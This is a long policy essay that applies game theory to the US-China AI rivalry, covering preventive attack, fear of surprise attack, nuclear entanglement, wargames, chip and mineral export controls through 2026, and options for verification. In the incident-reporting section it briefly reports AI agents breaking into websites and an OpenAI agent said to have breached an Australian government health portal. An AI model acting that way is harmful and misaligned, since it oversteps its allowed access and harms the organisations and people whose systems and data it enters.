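Sabotage becomes less attractive if the victim can keep working through it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry harder to disrupt. In the earlier example, if backups and dispersal cut sabotage's chance of working to 20%, it is worthwhile only when the rival is more than 83% likely to succeed, even without any risk of retaliation. But hidden and scattered data centres are harder to monitor, so the same measures could make the other side more afraid of what it can't see.

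### How a race could defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* argues against a race for superintelligence using its supporters' own assumptions. People who want the United States to race often assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, China's leaders should see an American project as a threat to their survival and consider war to stop it.

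Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but those who argue for racing assume that it does. The project might stay secret, but it would probably need too many chips and too much electricity to hide. Or China might believe it could win the race itself, but in that case the United States might lose.

The last possibility means that a larger lead makes the leader more likely to win the race but also gives the laggard more reason to fight. In the commitment example, suppose the threatened state gets 0.8 if it wins the race and 0.2 if its rival wins. An attack still leaves it with 0.3. In an even race, waiting is worth 0.5 on average, so it waits. If its rival has an 88% chance of winning, waiting is worth only 0.27, so it attacks. Attacking becomes the better choice once the rival's chance passes 83%.

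A Chinese government in this position could launch a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories rather than surrender or start a nuclear war. It might expect the conflict to stay limited, because Washington would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. Katzke and Futerman think having this option could make an attack more likely. A government might be more willing to try it because it seems less dangerous than a nuclear strike.

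War is only one of the three obstacles they describe. The winner would also have to keep control of the superintelligence and prevent the people who run it from seizing power at home. A country with a 70% chance of overcoming each obstacle would have only a 34% chance of overcoming all three, if the chances were independent.

This argument is strongest against people who are confident that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and weaker against a government that is unsure. A 5% chance of such an advantage was enough to make racing worthwhile in an earlier example, but justifying a preventive attack required a probability of two-thirds. Two unsure governments could therefore race for years without either wanting to attack. The danger would come later, if tests or intelligence reports suddenly convinced the government that was behind that its rival was about to succeed.

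A preventive attack is a bad choice only if at least one of four conditions holds. The loss may be small, as American officials decided about China's first bomb, or it may come slowly enough for the two sides to bargain over each step. The attack may be unlikely to stop the rival for long, or too likely to bring nuclear retaliation. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race. If so, the loss may be smaller, because a country that can still retaliate is harder to push down to 0.2. But a government that is about to lose its nuclear deterrent, or thinks it is, might feel that it has little time left to act.

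### When each side fears a surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described another way for two governments to end up in a war that neither wants. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may fear that the other will shoot out of fear, which gives him a reason to shoot first. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

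A simple game shows how it works. These are one state's illustrative payoffs in a crisis:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −10 |
| **State strikes** | −4 | −7 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Even a successful first strike loses the attacker 4, so a state that is sure its rival will wait should also wait. But if it is sure its rival will strike, it should strike too, because it loses 7 by striking and 10 by being struck first. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both strike.

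If q is the chance that the rival will strike, the average loss from waiting is 10q. The loss from striking is 4 if the rival waits and 7 if the rival strikes too, or 4 + 3q on average. Waiting is better as long as q is below four-sevenths, or about 57%.

Suppose the loss from being struck first rises from 10 to 16, perhaps because the state's forces have come to depend on satellites and networks that an attacker could disable. Waiting is then better only if q is below about 31%. The only change is that each government has more to lose by waiting too long. Neither wants war more than it did before, and a first strike brings no greater gain.

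Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. Suppose Washington sees a 20% chance that Beijing has already decided to strike. That is below the 31% limit, so Washington should wait. But if Beijing hasn't decided, there might be a 15% chance that it will strike because it fears Washington. The total chance is then 20% plus 15% of the remaining 80%, or 32%, which is just enough to make striking the better choice, even though Washington thinks Beijing will probably wait. With the limit at 57%, the same fears would not lead to an attack.

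The incentive to strike first would probably be stronger in a conventional war over Taiwan than in a nuclear exchange. American aircraft would be parked at a few bases in Japan and Guam within range of Chinese missiles, and a Chinese invasion fleet would be exposed while it gathered in port. Each side could save some of its own forces by hitting the other's first. Secret access to a rival's networks increases the pressure to strike early, while missile submarines reduce it.

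Pre-emptive wars are rare. Dan Reiter, in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Striking first can be attractive when the enemy's forces are exposed. In 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a few hours while its planes stood in the open. Reiter thought that governments usually hold back for political reasons, because a country that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies.

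That record is reassuring, but it comes mostly from crises in which leaders had days to think. Faster weapons and software may leave them less time to find out whether an alarm is false. A cyberattack might also seem less politically risky than a bombing raid because the attacker can deny it.

Fear of a surprise attack should not cause a war if a country can absorb the first blow. If dispersed aircraft and backup networks reduce the loss from being struck first to 7, the same as when both sides strike, then waiting is better as long as there is any chance that the rival will wait too. A country can make these preparations alone and without threatening its rival. But they will make its government more patient only if it believes they will work.

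### How one network failure could become a nuclear crisis

Nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. James Acton, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this entanglement in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). For example, American early-warning satellites can detect nuclear missiles and help defend against conventional ones. In a war over Taiwan, China might want to blind those satellites so that more of its conventional missiles got through. If it did, the United States would also lose part of its warning system against a nuclear attack.

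Acton describes several ways such an attack could lead to nuclear war. The victim might think its enemy was preparing to use nuclear weapons. It might fear that its own nuclear forces would soon be unable to respond. Or it might want to destroy some of the enemy's nuclear weapons before it lost too many sensors to do so. The attacker might not have wanted any of this, or even known that the equipment had a nuclear role.

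In a hypothetical crisis, China is holding large naval exercises around Taiwan, and the United States has sent more ships. American intelligence officers want to know if the exercises are a cover for an invasion, so they use their hidden access to a Chinese military network to search for orders. They mean only to copy messages, but their program crashes part of the network. Chinese commanders lose contact with several missile brigades, including some with nuclear weapons, because the network serves both conventional and nuclear forces.

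China's warning software compares the failure with American tactics in its training data. Its developers had no data from a real war with the United States, so they trained it on exercises in which American attacks began with a loss of communications. The software rates an attack as likely and recommends moving mobile launchers out of their bases. A Chinese general agrees, because launchers are easier to destroy in a known place and moving them doesn't commit China to firing.

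American satellites detect the launchers leaving. Some carry the DF-26, a missile that can have either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and nobody can tell from above which one it has. The American software reports that China may be preparing to fire. Washington puts its bombers on alert so that it won't lose them on the ground.

Washington then tells Beijing, truthfully, that it has not attacked. But Chinese officials suspect that the United States has a quantum computer that can forge digital signatures. If so, American officers could send false orders to the missing brigades, or false reports from the brigades to Beijing. The officials can no longer trust messages that say all is well, so they send officers by road to check. This takes six hours, while both countries' forces stay on alert.

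By this point each government has some reason to fear a surprise attack. Suppose Chinese officials initially put the chance of one at 10%, and the network failure, the American alert and the doubtful message each double the odds. Their estimate rises to 47%, above the 31% limit in the more dangerous version of Schelling's game. But these aren't separate pieces of evidence, because the network failure led China to move its launchers, which led the Americans to go on alert. An official who knew this and counted only the failure would put the chance of attack at 18% and wait.

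A similar failure has happened without causing a crisis. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut normal communications between launch officers and 50 nuclear missiles at an American base in Wyoming for most of an hour. The United States was not in a confrontation with another nuclear power, so its officers had little reason to suspect an attack. During a standoff around Taiwan, the same fault would have been much more frightening.

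The hypothetical crisis could have stopped at several points. Separate networks for nuclear forces would have kept the first failure small. With an extra hour, officers might have traced it to a crashed program. Washington could have admitted the intrusion, although that would have meant giving up a valuable source and confessing to spying during a standoff. The two governments could also have agreed beforehand on a way to send reassurances without public-key encryption, such as printed code tables or a trusted envoy. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took half a day to arrive, and the two countries set up a direct link the following year.

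Militaries still share equipment partly because separation has drawbacks. Two sets of satellites cost more than one. A country might also want its rival to worry that an attack on its conventional forces could lead to nuclear war, because that fear could deter the attack. Sharing equipment may therefore make a war less likely to start but more dangerous if one does.

### What people do in simulated crises

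Researchers cannot observe a superintelligence race or a nuclear war, so they have asked people to act them out. In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams play AI companies and governments, including those of the United States and China. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that races between the teams were often destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was often important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

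RAND has run exercises in which players advise an American president. In one described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response than those who didn't. This fits the commitment problem, in which a government's willingness to act depends on how much it expects to lose by waiting.

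Another report in the series, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), covers four runs of a two-turn exercise about a major cyberattack. RAND did not tell players at first who was responsible, and finding out became one of their main needs. A real government in that position would have to choose between acting on a guess and giving a possible attacker more time.

These games are better for revealing problems than for estimating how likely a war is. Players know that nobody will die, and many are not the people who would make the real decision. Designers also choose what the players can do and what the technology can achieve. If a breakthrough always brings a large advantage in the game, players will learn to fear a rival's breakthrough. The people who ran Intelligence Rising reported patterns they had noticed and did not compare groups that played under different conditions.

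*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), a more controlled study by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, used a war game with 580 players. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, some knew their own system was vulnerable, and others had neither or both. The results give some evidence that fear of being vulnerable does not create an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

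That confidence would be hard to correct in a crisis, because the weapon's first full test might be the attack that starts a war.

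## Do Washington and Beijing behave as the models predict?

The United States and China have fought over the chips, minerals and software behind AI since 2022, and their moves and the dates of those moves are public. A move fits the theory if it was a best response to what the government making it knew and feared at the time.

### Chips and minerals

On 7 October 2022, the United States stopped China from buying the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. American officials knew Chinese military laboratories used American chips, and feared that better ones would help China design weapons and train military AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, said the aim was to keep China from buying or making chips "critical for military advantage". Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser,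 had said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. Until then the goal had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

Given those beliefs, the controls made sense. A state can improve its chance of winning a race by slowing its rival, without dropping any of its own precautions. China had no advanced chips to withhold in return. It complained to the World Trade Organization, put more state money into its own chip industry and, in August 2023, began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics and military equipment.

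On 2 December 2024, the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The ban did not get China more chips, so it makes sense as a best response only if Beijing was looking ahead and wanted Washington's next control to do more harm to the United States.

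That threat proved useful in 2025. In April, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China put controls on seven rare earth elements, some of which go into powerful magnets for cars and missiles. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. That summer Washington lifted new limits on chip-design software, and China let more magnets through. In September the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, and in October China answered with sweeping rare earth controls. Both sides shelved these measures under a truce later that month, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts.

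The two governments behaved more like players of "tit for tat", who punish each breach and return to cooperation when the other side does. Under the grim trigger strategy described earlier, the first breach would have ended restraint for good. Washington and Beijing could play tit for tat because trade measures are easy to see and reverse, but a breakthrough in AI may be hard to see and hard to reverse.

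Controls on quantum technology have followed a different course. In November 2021, the Commerce Department restricted sales to several Chinese quantum organisations, citing fears that their work would help the PLA break encryption and counter submarines. In September 2024, it began requiring licences to export quantum computers with as few as 34 qubits, if their error rates were low enough, and some of the refrigerators that keep quantum chips near absolute zero. A 34-qubit machine can't break any code in use, so the controls targeted what China might build later. China was mostly a buyer of this equipment and had little to withhold, so its best response was to develop its own. The race model predicts this behaviour when the shared danger is close to zero.

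### Smuggled chips and copied models

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips found other ways to use them. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with helping send restricted Nvidia chips to China, and he has pleaded not guilty, The Straits Times reported. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain'*. Other Chinese companies legally rented chips in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

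Finding another source is an obvious best response for a company cut off from its supplier. But it is poor evidence of whether Beijing would cheat on an arms agreement, because China never agreed to these limits.

The United States also accuses about half a dozen Chinese companies of "industrial scale" distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one without permission. China calls the accusation unfounded. In the race model, copying makes second place more valuable, so stopping it would increase the first-mover gain and make mutual restraint harder. An American company would still be right to want its work protected.

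In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and placed export controls on some advanced AI models. It treated online access to a model as a controlled release, although it had earlier advised that remote use of software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). China's proposed ban on exporting AI hacking tools reflects a similar fear.

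### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued a rule limiting Chinese companies' ability to rent US AI chips abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The most advanced chips also need licences to enter Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, and Chinese companies can still rent chips inside the United States.

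American officials had some reason for concern. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, a White House official accused the company of using illegally obtained chips through Thailand, but China's government disputed this. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that, before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected renting to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. Closing the rental gap was therefore a plausible best response for a government that wanted to stay ahead. Tencent's president has since said that its model training will slow.

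The rule also endangered an unspoken bargain in which Washington held off on new technology limits and China kept exporting minerals. On 17 November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. It could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban expire ten days later, but on 24 November it extended the suspension until 27 January 2027.

A mild answer can still be a best response. Suppose, for illustration, that China gains 50 if Washington withdraws the rule and loses 30 if Washington imposes a new round of controls instead. Restoring the ban at once makes sense only if the chance that Washington backs down is above 37.5%. If Beijing puts that chance at 20%, retaliating loses it 14 on average, so it does better to wait and keep the threat. The two-month extension fits this reasoning. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban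 on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, noted that the extension roughly matches the life of the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January.

But if Beijing had restored the ban, different payoffs could have made that look rational too. The theory can explain almost any single move if we choose the payoffs afterwards. A fairer test is whether each government's choices fit the goals it had stated beforehand.

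### What the two governments say they want

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His declaration in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" and his refusal to slow AI development express the same belief, which in the race model means that A is far larger than B.

Chinese documents also describe a contest. The Communist Party's guidelines for the five-year plan that began in 2026 call for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields such as chips. They also call for taking the lead in industrial uses of AI, and name quantum technology, fusion power and brain-computer interfaces as future sources of growth. A separate government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by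 2030.

The plans emphasize different goals. A country can reach 90% adoption whatever its rival does, but it can be dominant only if its rival is not. If these plans reflect what leaders believe, they support Mueller's suggestion that Beijing might be content to come second. But governments write published plans partly for investors, local officials and foreign readers, and are unlikely to reveal any hopes for codebreaking in them.

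### One race or several?

Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that China is running several races at once, and that its policymakers and most of its industry care more about making AI efficient, getting people to use it and building it into physical products than about reaching AGI. Spending figures support his argument. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five races, including those to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that other countries use.

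If Chan is right, the two countries could both get much of what they want, and the game is less hostile than in the RAND model. But China's spending doesn't show what it would do if it could buy the best chips. Without them, it has to make do with efficient models and wide adoption. Some Chinese companies do want to reach the frontier. When Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese company Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long".

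China's response when it could buy more chips is a better clue to how long it expects the race to last. In January 2026, the United States agreed to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). China then in effect blocked H200 imports so that its companies would use domestic chips. A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would have taken every chip it could get. Beijing gave up some speed now to depend less on the United States later, which suggests that it expects a long contest, though not necessarily a friendly one.

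Chinese buyers behaved differently from one another. Reuters reported that a university with close ties to the PLA bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist.

### Who decides?

The models treat each country as one player, but two members of Trump's cabinet disagree about selling advanced chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to withhold them to protect the American lead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick believes selling them could make China dependent on American suppliers and give Washington leverage, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026). Either policy could be a best response. Bessent's is better if the race will be short, because China would have no time to build a substitute. Lutnick's is better if the race will be long and China would otherwise build its own chips. But his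 policy works only if China accepts that dependence, and the blocked H200 imports suggest it won't.

The dispute came to a head over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China and denies wrongdoing. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, reported that Bessent challenged Lutnick for not blacklisting the company. The Commerce Department denied that the exchange took place. Curi and Caputo also found that the department had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. Trump said Lutnick might have delayed because acting could have caused a "blow-up with China", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*.

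This helps explain the timing of the November rule. In January 2025, analysts were already describing how Chinese companies rented chips abroad, as in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*. The Biden administration issued a broad rule on overseas chips that month, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Washington then waited 18 months before acting against renting. It acted a few days after Huang resigned as head of Nvidia over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, while Congress and the press were asking why Commerce had done so little. (Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.) Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that, according to the rule's text, Treasury and the National Security Council directed its writing. The United States might want such a rule out of fear of China, but the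 domestic scandal explains much better why it came that week.

Companies shape policy in both directions. Nvidia has argued for selling more chips to China, while firms that sell to the Pentagon have promoted the idea of a race. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI and later a co-author of the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Scale AI won several defence contracts. Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress that Alibaba and ByteDance had suggested changes to the American conditions for selling chips to China, and that he had passed on their position to US agencies. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of them.

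Elections also matter. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and many of them want stricter chip controls. The House has already passed a bill on remote access, and another bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, thinks the equipment bill would cross a "pretty big red line" for Beijing.

Divisions like these make a country harder to trust even when its president means what he says. Suppose Beijing sees a 60% chance that a cautious camp will control American AI policy next year. It thinks there is a 90% chance that this camp would hold back if in control, and a 20% chance that its opponents would. The overall chance of American restraint is then 62%, just below the 64% at which Beijing would do better to hold back too in the earlier coordination game. If Beijing put the cautious camp's chance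 of control at 70%, the overall chance would rise to 69%, and holding back would be its better choice. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Chinese officials see the fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to".

Outsiders know far less about arguments inside the Chinese government than about those in Washington. Beijing's responses may look more consistent than Washington's only because its ministries don't argue in public.

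### When money wins

The United States has also relaxed some limits for reasons that have little to do with winning a race. In April 2025, the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, the administration said sales could resume. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China and that the government would take 25% of the revenue.

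The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule caps shipments of each chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, and sellers must show that American customers won't go short. A government that thought second place meant defeat would not let companies sell its rival up to half as many chips as they sold at home, even with safeguards. But Washington has kept Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market at considerable cost to American companies. In November 2026 Trump suggested that China might get the current Blackwell generation in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced.

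### Prisoner's dilemma, mistrust or trade war?

The rivalry could be a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game that mistrust has pushed towards racing, or an ordinary economic rivalry that politicians and companies describe as an arms race. Each predicts different behaviour:

| Situation | Prisoner's dilemma | Coordination game | Economic rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A government can verify that its rival has slowed down** | It keeps racing | It slows down too | It does whatever earns more |
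| **It could break an agreed limit unseen** | It breaks the limit | It keeps the limit if it trusts its rival | It breaks the limit if that is profitable |
| **It could sell its best technology to its rival** | It refuses | It refuses unless trust is high | It sells at the right price |
| **It makes demands in talks** | Penalties large enough to stop cheating | Ways to check what the other is doing | Lower tariffs and more purchases |

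Much of the record fits economic rivalry. In Shenzhen, Trump's requests in his opening remarks were about farm goods, and the two sides discussed cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade. Neither those remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. The H200 sales and the long delay over rented chips also fit that explanation.

But some restrictions remain even when trade relations improve. The United States has not allowed sales of its best chips to China during the truce. China suspended its general minerals ban but kept its ban on exports to American military users. Both governments are giving up sales to keep these goods from the other's armed forces, which an ordinary trade dispute would not explain. The evidence fits a trade rivalry with a smaller security contest inside it. The two can affect each other, as when China restricted mineral exports to resist limits on chips.

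It is harder to tell whether that security contest is a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. The truce of 2025 is consistent with both, because players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma also restrain themselves when they fear retaliation. Official statements lean towards the prisoner's dilemma, because they give little weight to a shared disaster. Trump dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as "a hoax", and Beijing called them "fearmongering". If both leaderships really expect so little harm from the shared risk, better information about each other would not stop them from racing. Yet Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Trump said after Shenzhen that both men favour moderate safety rules.

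January 2027 will provide a partial test. If both governments settle tariffs and farm purchases and then extend the truce while the chip rule stays in force, that would support the economic reading. If China restores the minerals ban over chips despite a good tariff offer, security probably matters more to it than its recent patience suggests. Neither result would show whether restraint in AI itself is possible. Testing that would require one country to slow its most advanced work, the other to be able to confirm it, and observers to see how the second country responded.

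## What could change the incentives?

In the coordination game, a state holds back only if its trust in its rival is greater than r divided by c. Governments could make restraint easier by reducing the first-mover gain, r, by recognising a larger shared risk cost, c, or by giving each other better grounds for trust. The first-mover gain itself depends on how much racing raises a state's chance of coming first and how much better first place is than second. In the earlier example, first place was worth 100, second place 20, and c was 25:

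| Change to the example | r | Required trust |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 16 | 0.64 |
| **Racing alone raises the chance of coming first from 50% to only 55%, not 70%** | 4 | 0.16 |
| **The gap between first and second place halves, from 80 to 40** | 8 | 0.32 |
| **The shared risk cost doubles, from 25 to 50** | 16 | 0.32 |

A government that sees a 60% chance of restraint would race with the original numbers but hold back after any one of these changes.

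### Making haste less useful

In the RAND model, a state that races saves time by dropping precautions. Skipping safety tests that add six months to a two-year project could turn a narrow defeat into a victory, but skipping tests that add only two weeks would rarely change who wins. Making safety work faster and cheaper would therefore reduce the incentive to skip it.

Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes joint safety research and advance notice of major new models. The United States has shared a safety method with a rival before. In 1962, the Pentagon publicly described the electronic locks it was fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent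 unauthorised use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

A developer could use the time saved by shared testing methods to build AI even faster, and a good test for dangerous skills could help a rival train a model to have them. Companies own most of these methods, so both they and the two governments would have to agree to share them. Either country could also publish its own methods without waiting for the other. Faster tests would change little if the race were so close that two weeks would decide it.

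### Making second place less frightening

The leading country could promise to share the benefits of AI, which would make second place worth more. If the winner handed over 20 of its 100 points, the gap between first and second place would fall from 80 to 40. But nobody could force the winner to keep its promise, which is the commitment problem. Sharing a little at each stage would be more believable than promising a large share at the end. Any sharing would also need the consent of the country that thinks it is winning, and Trump has ruled it out. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said after the September summit, according to CBS News.

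A country can make second place less harmful to itself without the other country's agreement. It can repair its power grid's software, move to post-quantum encryption and make sure that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Suppose such measures raise the value of second place for the United States from 20 to 40. They also make first place less valuable to China, because a stronger loser is harder to coerce. If first place falls from 100 to 80 for China, r drops from 16 to 12 on both sides and required trust falls to 0.48, without any action by China.

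Frelinger and Mueller follow this reasoning in the AGI Rideout strategy they propose for the United States. They want the government to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons.

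Congress and American companies would have to agree to pay for this, but it wouldn't need Beijing's consent. The work would be slow because small organisations own so much of what needs protecting. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, for example, and most serve only a few thousand people. The military part could also alarm China, because a new defence against Chinese drones and missiles would protect Taiwan but could also protect American forces while they attacked.

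Mazarr makes resilience the centre of a broader plan he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. The investment goal is a weakness, because a government can describe almost any amount of racing as an effort not to fall behind.

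### Agreeing on the danger

Leaders act on what they believe c to be, and evidence can change that belief. In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists separately calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", so Soviet leaders did not have to take an American warning on trust. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that this knowledge had encouraged him to act. Studies since then have disagreed about how severe the cooling would be.

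A joint assessment of AI risks could have a similar effect. It would also show each government what the other had seen. In the earlier example, both governments took the danger seriously but raced anyway, because each thought there was a 40% chance that the other didn't take it seriously.

Publishing incident reports would provide some of the evidence. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to notify the other country would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online resources. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on what counts as serious. Kyle Chan suggested counting incidents that cause major physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Other countries would also have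 evidence to offer, such as Australia, which has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

Companies may resist reporting incidents because the reports can lead to lawsuits and show criminals which defences failed. Reports could also make the race worse. When hundreds of AI agents break into a company, the attack shows that people can lose control of AI, but also how useful such agents would be against an enemy. Hiroshima similarly made nuclear war more frightening and the bomb more desirable. If an incident raises c from 25 to 35 but widens the gap between first and second place from 80 to 120, required trust rises from 0.64 to 0.69.

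### Checking what a rival is doing

Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which gives inspectors something to look for. Brundage notes that only a few companies make these chips and the machines that produce them, and that large computing sites need visible construction and a great deal of power. He would build a monitoring system around these features, modelled on the international agencies that check nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. At present, outsiders can learn some things much more easily than others:

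| Question | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| **Where are the largest computing sites?** | Usually a good deal, from construction and electricity use |
| **How much computing power does a country have?** | A rough estimate, less reliable if it smuggles chips or makes its own |
| **Who is using a site?** | Often unclear, because companies rent chips in other countries |
| **What are the chips doing?** | Very little from outside, including whether the work is civilian or military |
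| **How good are the training methods?** | Little, unless the developer publishes them |

Even imperfect monitoring can help. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance that its rival is holding back, but needs to see a 64% chance before it will hold back too. It inspects the rival's sites and finds nothing. If inspectors would catch cheating 80% of the time and never accuse an honest state, the government's trust rises to 83%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, trust rises to 59%, which is still too low. With these numbers, inspections need at least a 44% chance of catching cheating. If other measures had already cut the required trust to 32%, the government could hold back without inspections.

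Noticing cheating sooner could also change the incentives. In the repeated game with c at 10, the threat to race in response worked only if a breakthrough was less than 62.5% likely in the time a state needs to notice cheating and respond. If the chance of a breakthrough is 10% a month, it is 72% over a year, so a state can rely on the threat if it notices cheating within a month but not if it needs a year.

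Better algorithms make monitoring harder because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If that amount falls by two-thirds a year, an agreement that covers sites with more than 100,000 chips would have to cover sites with about 11,000 after two years. China's effort to build its own chips, which American export controls have encouraged, will also make foreign sales records less informative. A monitoring agreement would need the participation of the United States and China, and probably of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make the chips or the equipment used to produce them.

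Rivals can start by limiting what they can check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three. An AI agreement might similarly begin with the largest computing sites and leave smaller ones for later. That would still miss much of the military use of AI, because a trained model can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

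### Why AI resists arms control

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, put AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear weapons need unusual equipment that inspectors can recognise, and a country can let them inspect it without opening the rest of its economy. AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its civilian and military versions are often identical. To be sure that a rival was not using AI for war, inspectors would have to look into its military and commercial secrets.

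Countries have good reason to fear such inspections. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services. An inspector who could confirm that a Chinese data centre was training only a medical model might also learn enough to copy the model or sabotage the site. Brundage hopes for methods that reveal only violations, but these methods need much more research.

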